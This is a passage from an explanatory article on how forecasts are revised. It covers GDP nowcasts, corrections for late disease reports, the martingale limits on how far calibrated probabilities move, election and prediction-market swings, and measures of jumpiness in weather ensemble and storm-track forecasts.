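| 4 December | Employment | 1.8% | 1.38 | 1.30 | −1.95 |

The drop on 27 November came from higher imports, but unlike the gold imports, these were partly offset elsewhere in the forecast. The contribution from trade fell by 1.4 points while the contribution from equipment investment rose by 0.5, presumably because some of the imports were machines.

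The rise on 1 December had less support in the data. The contribution of consumer spending went up by 0.8 points, although neither release that day measured consumer spending. The Institute for Supply Management's monthly factory survey is one of the first figures for a new month, and GDPNow uses it to update the factor that helps estimate data not yet published, so a strong survey can raise the estimates for much of the economy at once. Three days later, the employment report reversed nearly all of the rise.

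The same survey came out on the days of the highest and lowest nowcasts for early 2025. The nowcast fell from 3.9% on 3 February to 3.0% a day later, and rose from −3.7% on 1 April to −3.0% a day later. Higgins and McTier (2022), in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, found that in 2021 and early 2022 the nowcasts became less accurate after the first two surveys of a quarter. This no longer happened when they reran those quarters with a revised model. Readers should still be wary of a GDPNow figure from the first working days of a month until the employment report is out.

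### How large the errors are before a release

Almuzara and colleagues give the error of the New York Fed's model at three horizons, measured against the first official figure. The table converts their mean squared errors to typical errors by taking the square root:

| Time before the GDP release | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| One month | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
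| One day | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |

Before the pandemic, two months of data reduced the typical error by only about a quarter, and afterwards they didn't reduce it at all. Both columns come from the reconstruction, so forecasts made at the time might have been less accurate.

GDPNow's errors also tend to shrink as the release approaches, but they remain large. The average absolute error of its final nowcasts from 2011 to mid-2025 was 0.77 percentage points. Higgins and McTier put it at about 0.5 in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 from the start of the pandemic until early 2022. The errors of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* were almost the same, at 0.5 and 1.7.

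The average error is 0.77 points, so a final nowcast of 0.4% is only weak evidence of whether the official figure will be above or below zero.

### Incomplete counts of the sick

Disease surveillance has a simpler version of the same problem. Forecasters use the newest case counts before all the reports have come in, so the last few counts are too low and a growing epidemic can look as if it has peaked.

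Reich (2020), in *A critical evaluation of COVID-19 pandemic forecasts*, describes a case from the New England flu season of 2017–18. The surveillance data available on 29 December ran to 23 December and ended with a dip. One model forecast a continued decline, while another gave the dip little weight and forecast growth. The missing reports later showed that flu had been increasing all along.

The basic correction is to divide each count by the share of reports that has normally arrived by that point. Suppose, in an invented outbreak, that cases grow by 10% a day and a health department looks at its data on Friday evening:

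| Day | True cases | Usual share reported by Friday | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 110 | 90% | 99 | 110 |
| Wednesday | 121 | 75% | 91 | 121 |
| Thursday | 133 | 50% | 67 | 134 |
| Friday | 146 | 20% | 29 | 145 |

The reported numbers fall by 70% from Monday to Friday, while the true numbers rise by almost half. The department learns the usual shares from older days, for which it knows both the final count and the number of reports received after one day, two days and so on.

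As in the news decomposition, the count is compared with what was expected. If Friday had had as many cases as Thursday, about 27 reports would have arrived by the evening. The department received 29, so Friday's count is evidence of growth even though it is less than half of Thursday's. A model that fits a trend to the raw counts will show a decline instead, and the newest count, which is the least complete, will usually have the greatest weight in the fit.

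The correction is uncertain for the latest days, where it matters most. Even if each of Friday's 146 cases has exactly a 20% chance of being reported the same day, the number of reports will typically vary by about 5 either way. Dividing the number of reports by 0.2 makes that variation five times as large, so the corrected count could easily be from 122 to 170. A health department should therefore publish a range for those days.

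The shares can also change. If Friday is a holiday and only 15% of the reports arrive, the department will receive 22 and correct them to 110, which again looks like a fall from Thursday's 134. Wolffram's *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time* (2025) documents sudden changes in reporting delays in German data on COVID-19 hospitalisations. Even so, in his comparison of several teams' nowcasts, the nowcasts effectively reduced the bias from late reports, and combining them worked best.

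## How far a well-calibrated probability should move

A nowcasting model's estimate can change only in response to the part of a data release that the model did not predict. Any sound forecast behaves similarly, because a forecaster who expected the next news to raise the forecast would already have raised it. We can use this principle to work out how far a probability should move and how often it should reverse.

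### Why the average revision should be zero

Suppose that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election and that a poll comes out tomorrow. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the poll will be good for her, which would raise her chance of winning to 66%. A bad poll must then lower it to 46%, because

0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 46% = 60%

The general rule is the law of total probability:

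P(A) = sum over all possible news of P(news) × P(A | news)

Today's forecast of the event A is P(A), and P(A | news) is what tomorrow's forecast will be if that news arrives. Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, so the average revision is zero. The same argument covers every later day, so the sequence of forecasts is a martingale. Aldous (2013) notes in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* that this holds for any event, as long as the forecaster's information only grows.

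Under this rule, a forecaster should not be able to predict her own revisions on average. If she expects tomorrow's forecast to average 63%, she should say 63% today. Someone with information she lacks may still be able to predict her revisions. For example, a campaign aide who knows that a scandal is about to break expects the forecast to fall, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

The rule doesn't forbid large revisions. A sound forecast of a coin toss goes from 50% to either 0 or 100% in one step.

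### Long drifts in one direction

A forecast can be more likely to rise than fall even when its average revision is zero, because the rises can be smaller than the falls. Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, gives the example of Emmanuel Macron, who in January 2022 had about a 60% chance of re-election as French president that year. News about a favourite is more likely to be good than bad, so his chance might rise to 63% with probability two-thirds or fall to 54% with probability one-third, which averages 60%. If the favourite keeps doing well, the forecast climbs in small steps for months.

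Forecasts for questions with a deadline drift even more. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that a war starts, and the question is whether one will start within 26 weeks. The forecast begins at 40.9%. It falls to 39.7% after a week without war, but would jump to 100% if a war started. There is a 59% chance that no war starts, in which case a sound forecast falls every week for 26 weeks.

A forecaster who avoided the small cuts by going to zero at the start would be completely wrong 41% of the time, so the small cuts alone don't show that this forecaster reacts too slowly. Lewis suggests checking calibration over many questions instead. If a forecaster reacts too slowly, events given an 80% chance will tend to happen more than 80% of the time.

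### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use the martingale property to measure how much a probability should move. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and the *uncertainty* of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. In a sound forecast, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

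Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, where the average of q is p. The average movement, (q − p)², is then the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by the same amount on average, from p − p² to p minus the average of q². Since average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty at every step, their totals are also equal. If the forecast runs until the outcome is known, uncertainty ends at zero, so the average total movement is p(1 − p) at the starting probability.

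Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads:

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16.

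The average total movement is the same whether news arrives in small pieces or all at once, but small pieces take more revisions. Thomas Kwa's forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies this to the probability that AI leads to human extinction. A belief that starts at 50% should have a total movement of 0.25 on average. If it always moves by one percentage point, each step adds 0.01² = 0.0001, so it will take 2,500 steps on average, or nearly five a week for ten years. Starting from 20% it takes 1,600 steps, and from 1% only 99.

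A commenter named Lawrence replied that news usually comes in lumps. With steps of ten points, the average number of steps is only 25. In an extreme case, where people learn only whether the catastrophe has happened yet, their probability falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and the expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point is 0.5. The two later agreed that changes of at least a point in most weeks are consistent with rational updating under many reasonable assumptions, but they advised people not to aim for such changes.

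Very large movement in a single sequence of forecasts is evidence that the forecasts are unsound. Movement is never negative, so its average limits how often it can be large. If a forecast that starts at 50% had more than a 5% chance of a total above 5, its average movement would exceed 0.25, the limit for a sound forecast. With more careful proofs, Augenblick and Rabin lower this 5% cutoff to about 2.07, and they suspect that the true figure is about 1.31. A forecast that changed by 20 points each time would need 33 changes to reach even 1.31.

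The made-up weather office put the chance of more than 20 degrees on Saturday at 84%, 39%, 84%, 21% and then 69%. If Saturday reached 22 degrees, the probability finally moved to 100%, making the total movement 1.13. That is more than eight times the 0.13 that a forecast starting at 84% should average. By the same argument, a well-calibrated forecast has at most a 12% chance of moving this much, which is all we can conclude from the probabilities alone. One such week is grounds for suspecting that the office's forecasts are poorly calibrated, and a few more would be strong evidence.

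### How often a sound forecast can reverse

Suppose a well-calibrated forecast gives an event a 90% chance, and let r be the chance that the forecast ever falls to 50%. In half of the cases where the forecast falls that far, the event doesn't happen. These cases add r × 50% to the chance that the event doesn't happen, which is only 10% in total, so r can be at most 20%.

More generally, a sound forecast at p has at most a (1 − p)/(1 − b) chance of ever falling to b or below. With b at 50%:

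| Forecast now | Greatest chance of ever falling to 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |

If the forecast moves only in small steps, these are the actual chances, because it can't reach zero without passing through 50%. If it can jump straight past 50%, it is less likely ever to be exactly 50%, but the limit still applies to the chance that it falls to 50% or below.

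If a forecast is updated often in small steps, a candidate with a 70% chance of winning therefore has a 60% chance of losing the lead at some point, and wins half of the races in which that happens. A newspaper that treats every such reversal as a blunder would criticise a sound forecaster in most of these races.

Aldous uses a betting argument to get a similar result for elections with many candidates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price is roughly the probability in per cent. Suppose a trader buys a contract on every candidate whose price reaches b. Each contract costs b, and exactly one will pay 100. If the prices are fair, the trader's average gain is zero, so if all the candidates start below b, an average of 100/b of them will reach it.

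He checked this against the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, a race many commentators thought unusually volatile as candidates such as Rick Perry and Newt Gingrich rose and collapsed. Three candidates reached a price of 33.3 and five reached 20, exactly the numbers expected. Ten reached 12.5, and candidates fell from 20 to 10 seven times, compared with eight expected in each case. The lack of a strong favourite at the start was enough on its own to produce most of the turmoil.

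### Forecasts of quantities

A point forecast has no such limit unless we also know its variance. For example, a sound forecast of an insurer's annual profit could have a 99.9% chance of jumping from £1 million to £99 million, if it also had a 0.1% chance of changing to a loss of about £98 billion. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, would still be £1 million. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of point forecasts, there is some situation in which a sound forecaster would almost certainly produce it.

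An event's outcome can only be 0 or 1, so its probability p determines the variance, p(1 − p). For a quantity, the forecaster has to state the variance separately. The squared revisions from the first forecast to the outcome should add up, on average, to the variance of the first forecast's error. For the weather office's Saturday forecast, that variance was 16, but the squared revisions add up to 76.

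Nordhaus proposed a test in 1987 that doesn't need the variance. In a sound forecast, past revisions should not help to predict later revisions or the final error. We can check this by collecting many pairs of successive revisions and fitting a line that predicts the second revision in each pair from the first. The slope should be zero. If it is 0.3, a one-point cut to a growth forecast is followed by another cut of 0.3 points on average, so the first cut was too small. A negative slope means revisions tend to be followed by revisions in the opposite direction.

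Nordhaus applied such tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 showed a positive correlation between successive revisions. The economists were revising too slowly, the opposite of the usual complaint. Nordhaus and Durlauf had found much the same in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), which examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. They suggest that the forecasters avoided large, rapid changes, which may explain much of the pattern.

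A single fixed-event sequence rarely has enough revisions for a useful test, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools sequences for different events. The test also depends on the interval between forecasts, so comparing successive weeks may miss an overreaction that the forecaster corrects three weeks later. The movement test avoids this problem because it checks whether probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, however long that takes. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of 100 sequences by forecasters who overreacted moderately to every signal, it detected the overreaction 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of successive changes.

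Neither test measures accuracy. A forecaster who says 50% before every coin toss passes both, and so does one who ignores half the available news but updates correctly on the rest.

### Why close races swing

The chance of winning an election is especially sensitive when the race is close. Suppose that a candidate needs more than 50% of the vote and that the error in the forecast of her vote share follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Her chance of winning is the share of that curve above 50%. The table shows what happens if her predicted share falls by 0.8 points:

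| Predicted share | Chance of winning | Share after the fall | Chance after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 62% | 49.7% | 43% |
| 52% | 89% | 51.2% | 77% |
| 54% | 99% | 53.2% | 98% |

In the first row, a fall in vote share too small for most polls to detect turns a likely win into a likely loss. Near a tie, each point of vote share changes the win probability by about 25 points, so a 0.4-point change in the predicted share can move the forecast by ten points. Two good forecasters could easily disagree about the share by that much.

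The limits on movement still apply to close races. If the polls are expected to move a lot before election day, the standard deviation should include that movement, which makes the probability less sensitive to each poll.

### Did the 2016 election forecasts move too much?

In the last five months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, FiveThirtyEight's estimate of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning ranged between 55% and 85%. Nassim Taleb thought that forecasts that year moved far too much. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, a contract that pays 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster's prices rise and fall predictably, a trader can buy from the forecaster at a low price and sell back at a high one.

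Taleb argues that the more uncertain the final vote is, the closer the forecast should be to 50% and the less it should move before election day. He lists a revision from 48% to 15% among the "stark errors" of 2016.

The first half of his argument is right. If the standard deviation in the example above were 4 points instead of 1.6, the fall from 50.5% to 49.7% of the vote would lower the chance of winning only from 55% to 47%.

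*Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (Clayton, 2019) shows that greater uncertainty about a race need not keep the forecast closer to 50%, because polls also move more in a more uncertain race. Suppose that two candidates start level and public opinion then follows a random walk. Halfway through the campaign, the change so far has the same standard deviation, s, as the change still to come. A candidate's chance of winning depends only on the change so far divided by s, and this ratio has the same distribution whatever s is, so the two effects cancel exactly. In this model, the halfway forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it has a 30% chance of being below 15% or above 85%.

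Aldous derives the same result for sports matches between equal teams and checks it on 30 baseball games whose betting prices started near 50. Halfway through, prices ranged from 7 to 93. Six were between 40 and 60, as an even spread from 0 to 100 would predict. Only nine were below 25 or above 75, where an even spread would put 15. The real prices were therefore somewhat less extreme than the model's, but 24 of the 30 had still moved at least 10 points from 50.

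Clayton also argues that the trading opportunity doesn't exist. Probabilities that a forecaster derives consistently from the available information are automatically a martingale, so a trader who shares the forecaster's beliefs can't expect to profit from the revisions. A trader with better information might profit, but only by forecasting better than the forecaster does.

Sound forecasts can jump suddenly. When a home run tied a baseball game in the eighth inning in May 2008, the statistics website FanGraphs raised the San Diego Padres' chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%. Taleb's paper, which doesn't name FiveThirtyEight, criticises a sudden revision from 48% to 15%. That fall adds 0.11 to a forecast's movement, less than half of the 0.25 that a race starting near 50% should average. It would be a fault if the news didn't justify it, or if forecasts usually recovered after such falls.

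Part of Taleb's criticism still holds, because Clayton's guarantee applies only to forecasters who update consistently. Gelman (2020), in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts*, says that FiveThirtyEight clearly didn't use Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, so there is no reason to expect its forecasts to be a martingale. Gelman, a statistician who worked on a rival forecast for *The Economist*, also points out that polls tend to return to their earlier level after a swing. A sound forecast allows for this in advance. If a forecaster treats a temporary rise in the polls as permanent, the forecast will go up and then predictably come down, and Taleb's trader can make money.

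The 2016 forecasts alone can't show whether FiveThirtyEight made this mistake. We would need forecasts of many races. Imagine a forecast that went from 55% to 85% and back twice before the candidate lost. Its movement would be 4 × 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.66, compared with an expected 0.25. Small daily changes would add little, since 150 changes of one point total 0.015. Under the general limit, a sound forecast could still move at least this much up to 37% of the time.

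### Tests on large sets of forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper applies the movement test to three large sets of forecasts. The last column divides total movement by the total reduction in uncertainty, which should give 1:

| Forecasts | Events | Movement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' forecasts of world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs' baseball win probabilities, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
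| Betfair prices during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers, about 3,400 people recruited mostly through professional and alumni networks, moved their probabilities 20% too much. Random reporting errors probably don't explain this, because the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when probabilities are near 50%. Among the more active forecasters, those who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half (a correlation of 0.71).

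A well-calibrated forecast can still move by the wrong amount. FanGraphs moved slightly too little. Its method finds past games in the same situation and reports how often the team in that position won. This keeps the forecast calibrated but doesn't account for how the game reached that situation. If teams leading 2–0 always won and teams leading 2–1 won three times in four, a team that went from 2–0 to 2–1 would drop from 100% to 75%, but a sound forecast can never fall from 100%.

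Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved by close to the right amount. Excluding the smallest trades lowers the ratio from 1.05 to 1.01, so most of the excess movement was probably trading noise.

A ratio near 1 can hide errors that cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave people evidence of varying strength about a question with two equally likely answers. People overreacted to evidence that should have moved them from 50% to less than about 64%, and underreacted to stronger evidence. Similarly, prices of options on the S&P 500 share index implied probabilities that moved too much months before the options expired, when each day's news was weak evidence about the outcome. In the last two weeks, they moved too little or about the right amount. Small daily moves in a long-range probability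 therefore deserve more suspicion than a large move near the end.

The 2024 US presidential election produced much more data on political forecasts. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, studied 3.65 million trades on the exchange Polymarket and followed the price of a Trump victory after three events:

| Event | Largest move | Change after four hours |
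|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate, June | +11 cents | +2 cents |
| Assassination attempt on Trump, July | +11 cents | most of the rise remained |
| Biden's withdrawal, July | −4 cents | −2 cents |

One cent corresponds to one percentage point. Biden's withdrawal changed the race more than the debate did, but moved the price less. Traders had been expecting it, and the price of a victory for Kamala Harris, who replaced him, had started rising well before he withdrew. Tsang and Yang also find heavy trading in both directions, which suggests that traders disagreed about whom the withdrawal helped. The jump after the debate mostly disappeared within hours, so it looks more like a rush of buying than a lasting change in beliefs. This one case doesn't show that traders could have predicted the fall.

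In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. Daily price changes were either weakly or negatively correlated, meaning that in some markets a rise tended to be followed by a fall. Identical contracts also had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from these gaps peaked in the final two weeks. When the same contract has two different prices, at least one must be the wrong probability, so some of the movement in these markets was noise rather than news about the election.

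## Measuring how much a forecast jumps

The movement test works only for probabilities and needs many completed sequences of forecasts. Weather centres and sales planners often want a simpler number for how much their forecasts jump, so they can compare two models. Several such measures exist, and which of two forecasts is jumpier can depend on the measure used, because the measures are sensitive to different kinds of change.

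### Changes between updates and changes between dates

Suppose that the made-up weather office forecasts three days at once:

| Issued | Thursday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Tuesday | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Wednesday | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Temperatures rise smoothly along each row, by one or two degrees a day, but the forecasts in each column fall on Tuesday and recover on Wednesday. *Vertical stability* is agreement within a column, between forecasts of the same date from different origins. *Horizontal stability* is smoothness along a row, between forecasts of different dates from the same origin.

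Only vertical instability involves revision. A row can zigzag for a good reason, such as a cold front that will pass on Friday. If an office issued the same zigzagging values for the same dates every morning, its forecasts would have perfect vertical stability.

### Average revisions and variance

The table compares three measures of vertical stability on four sequences of forecasts for one Saturday. The top row is the office's original sequence.

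| Forecasts, Monday to Friday | Mean absolute revision | Variance | Flip-Flop Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 19, 23, 18, 21 | 4.25 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 24, 23, 21, 19, 18 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 24, 24, 24, 18, 18 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 24, 21, 24, 24, 24 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |

The *mean absolute revision* is the average size of the revisions, ignoring their direction. It is easy to calculate and explain, but it has the same value, 1.5 degrees, for a steady drift, a single large step and a small drop that the office reverses a day later. A user who has to make and then cancel plans would care about the difference.

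Supply-chain researchers have a measure called *forecast congruence*, which Kandrika Pritularga and Nikolaos Kourentzes proposed in 2024. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the variance of the forecasts made from different origins for the same date. This suits a planner for whom any disagreement between early and late forecasts is a problem, since an early order may be impossible to cancel. But variance doesn't depend on the sequence in which the forecasts were made. The drift in the second row has the same variance as the jumpy sequence because it consists of the same five numbers, sorted from high to low. The sequence with a single step has the highest variance, though it changes only once.

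### The Flip-Flop Index

Deryn Griffiths and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology designed the *Flip-Flop Index* to measure only the movement that a forecast takes back. They define it in a 2018 conference abstract, for n successive forecasts of one event, as

index = (sum of absolute revisions − (highest forecast − lowest forecast)) / (n − 2)

The office's revisions add up to 5 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 17 degrees. The forecasts range from 18 to 24, so a steady drift across that range would have taken only 6 degrees of revision, and the other 11 are excess. Five forecasts have three places where a revision can reverse the one before, so the index is 11/3, or about 3.7 degrees. For the drift from 24 to 18, the revisions add up to 6 and the range is 6, so the index is zero.

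*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains the formula's practical meaning with the example of a picnic. You plan to hold it if the chance of rain is below 40%, and otherwise to visit a museum. If the forecast goes from 30% to 50% and then to 35%, you change your plans twice, and so does anyone whose threshold lies between 35% and 50%. That range is 15 points wide, which is also the value of the index.

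With more forecasts, the index adds up everybody's reversals after their first. For the office's five forecasts, these depend on the temperature above which a pool opens:

| Pool's limit | Width of range | Reversals | Reversals after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 19 degrees | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 to 21 degrees | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 21 to 23 degrees | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 23 to 24 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each width by its value in the last column and adding the results gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 0 = 11, the excess in the formula. The index is therefore a fair summary for a public forecast, whose users have many different thresholds. A single pool manager would do better to count reversals at the pool's own limit.

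Wind direction needs a different formula because 350 degrees and 10 degrees are only 20 degrees apart. Griffiths and colleagues adapted the index and used it to compare the bureau's official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, with an automated blend of weather models. In southern Australia in the winter of 2020, the index for forecasts made three, two and one days ahead was above 30 degrees in 2.5% of the official sequences and 0.5% of the automated ones. The automated forecasts were also slightly more accurate at those lead times. The meteorologists' edits therefore seem to have made the forecasts less steady, even though forecasters say they hesitate to make changes they may have to reverse.

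An index of zero should not be the goal. An office that forecast 24 degrees every day regardless of the data would score zero, and so would one whose forecast for Saturday fell steadily from 24 to 18 when the temperature then reached 26. In a sound sequence, earlier revisions don't predict the direction of later ones, so if rises and falls are equally likely, about half of all revisions go the opposite way to the one before. If the office's stated errors were right and its revisions followed a normal curve, its index would average a little over half a degree. Its actual index of 3.7 is suspicious because it is far above that.

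Uwe Ehret's Convergence Index, proposed for rainfall forecasts in 2010, does take the outcome into account. It counts how often a forecast moves away from the true value or swings from one side of it to the other, and gives more weight to the last forecasts before the event. It therefore penalises a steady drift in the wrong direction. However, forecasters can calculate it only after the event is over.

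### Jumps in a whole weather map

A weather map contains thousands of numbers. For the jumpiness index, Zsótér and colleagues take the average difference between two successive forecasts over an area, such as north-western Europe, and divide it by the average standard deviation of the two maps:

jumpiness = average difference between the maps / average standard deviation within the maps

Without this division, a model with smooth maps would look steadier than one with detailed maps. The sign shows whether values rose or fell, so it can be used to count flip-flops.

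They applied the index to ECMWF and UK Met Office forecasts from February 2007 to August 2009, comparing the *control forecast*, the single run from the best estimate of current conditions, with the ensemble average. The two jumped about equally often, but the ensemble average flip-flopped clearly less, especially in the medium range.

Because the index averages over an area, opposite changes can cancel. If a new forecast moves a ridge of high pressure from the west of the area to the east, the forecast pressure falls in the west and rises in the east, and the index may be close to zero. The index also doesn't measure how far apart the ensemble members are.

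### Comparing whole ensembles

An ensemble can change while its average stays the same. If Monday's two-member ensemble forecasts 20 and 28 degrees and Tuesday's forecasts 23 and 25, the average is 24 both times, but Tuesday's forecast is much more certain. *Divergence* measures the change in the whole set:

d(f, g) = average |f − g| − ½ × average |f − f′| − ½ × average |g − g′|

The first average covers every pairing of a member of the old ensemble f with one of the new ensemble g. The other two cover every pairing within one ensemble, including each member with itself. Here, the distances between the two ensembles are 3, 5, 5 and 3, which average 4. The distances within Monday's ensemble average 4 and those within Tuesday's average 1. Subtracting half of each gives a divergence of 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 degrees.

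For single forecasts, divergence is the size of the revision. For ensembles, the same shift gives a smaller divergence when the members are more spread out. If both of Monday's members rise by 4 degrees, the divergence is 2. If the members had been closer together, at 23 and 25, the same rise would give 3. This is reasonable because a shift is less inconsistent with an earlier forecast that already covered a wide range.

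A sound ensemble narrows as the date approaches, so the divergence between its successive forecasts should not be zero. *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2024) uses a *divergence index* to separate flip-flops from trends. The index adds up the divergences between successive forecasts, subtracts the divergence between the first and last, and divides by the number of steps, much as the Flip-Flop Index does with single forecasts.

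The same problem affects ranges and probabilities. Zanotti's Multi-Quantile Change tracks a few chosen points of the forecast distribution, such as its 10% and 90% levels. Ma and colleagues object that it misses changes between and beyond those points, so they use a divergence instead.

### When the European ensemble jumps most

Richardson applied the divergence index to ECMWF forecasts of two large-scale weather patterns, the North Atlantic Oscillation and high pressure over Scandinavia that blocks the usual westerly winds. The forecasts covered the four winters from 2015–16 to 2018–19, at horizons of 1 to 15 days. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, the index averaged 0.42 for the control forecast, 0.14 for the ensemble average and 0.01 for the full ensemble, in units of the pattern's normal standard deviation. The last figure exaggerates how much steadier the full ensemble is, because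 divergence gives less weight to shifts when the ensemble is spread out. The other two figures are both plain distances, and the ensemble average's is a third of the control forecast's.

The ensemble's largest jumps tended to come 7 to 9 days ahead, while jumps in the control forecast kept growing to day 15. At very long horizons, a single forecast is like a day picked at random from past winters, and two random days differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average if the pattern follows a normal curve. Two ensembles at that range are similar because, with no information about the date, both reproduce the usual range of winter weather. Two ensembles for tomorrow are also similar, because both have little spread. In between, an ensemble can strongly favor a pattern that turns out to be wrong, so later ensembles may shift to another.

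The blocking forecasts for 14 December 2018 were the least consistent of the whole period. The ensemble of 5 December predicted blocking, the one of 7 December mostly didn't, and the one of 9 December correctly predicted it again. Richardson followed the first two forecasts day by day and found that the one of 7 December matched the real weather better up to 11 December. The forecast of 5 December was roughly right for the 14th, but its blocking was much too strong in the days before. An index would count the revision of 7 December as a flip-flop, although it was partly a correction.

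### How far a storm forecast normally moves

Knowing the usual size of a revision helps a user decide whether a new one is remarkable. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, measured this for named Atlantic storms in 2019–2021, using ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). They looked at revisions at right angles to the storm's path, which matter most for where it hits the coast.

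The average position of the ensemble typically moved by 80 to 90 km between a forecast five days ahead and the next one, issued 12 hours later. It moved by about 50 km between forecasts 72 and 60 hours ahead. The figures were similar for all three centres. The ECMWF average was typically about 175 km off at five days, so a shift of 80 km in half a day is routine.

Hurricane Laura, which hit Louisiana on 27 August 2020, was an unusual case. From 22 to 24 August, successive ECMWF ensembles alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall. The Met Office's forecasts changed little over those days. NCEP's forecasts started too far east and moved toward the true track mainly in two jumps, so their average divergence was high but their divergence index was ordinary.

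Laura was the jumpiest of all 139 cases for ECMWF. The jumpiest cases for one centre were rarely the jumpiest for another, and only one case stood out at two centres on the divergence index. All three centres were forecasting the same atmosphere, so the weather and gaps in the observations cannot explain most of the jumps. Richardson and colleagues suspect that individual models have faults or that the ensembles have too few members.

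### Does a steady forecast deserve more trust?

Forecasters often trust a forecast more if it has stayed the same for several runs. Richardson and colleagues tested this for storm tracks by comparing the size of a forecast's latest jump with its error, at horizons of 72 to 108 hours. They did the same with spread, the distance of the members from their average. A correlation of 1 would mean that jumps or spread predicted the size of the error perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help at all:

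| Centre | Latest jump and error | Spread and error | Flip-flopping over the whole sequence and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.45 to 0.67 | −0.30 |
| Met Office | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.47 | −0.01 |
| NCEP | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.27 to 0.44 | −0.30 |

Spread was the better guide to error almost everywhere. The last column uses the divergence index, and its negative values mean that sequences with more flip-flops had, if anything, slightly smaller errors. Average divergence, which includes trends, correlated with error at 0.54 to 0.67, but much of that correlation is arithmetic, since a forecast that starts far from the truth has to change a lot to reach it. Richardson and colleagues conclude that users should not treat consistency as a sign of confidence, in line with what Zsótér and colleagues had found for Europe.

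Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025), in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, argue that earlier runs carry usable information. They studied heavy rain in the French weather service's regional ensemble, which has 17 members and runs four times a day. Whenever the latest run showed a risk of heavy rain the next day, meaning at least one member above a given threshold, they counted how many of the three earlier runs had also shown one. They compared the forecasts with rain measured within 25 km of 164 weather stations from July 2022 to June 2023.

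Across all forecasts, the latest run's probabilities were about right. But they were too high for most thresholds when the risk was new, and too low when all three earlier runs had also shown it. The error was largest for persistent risks to which the latest run gave 15% or less. Marchal and colleagues then fitted a formula to correct the probabilities. It raised a 20% chance of more than 30 mm of rain to 30% if the risk had persisted, and cut it almost to zero if the risk was new.

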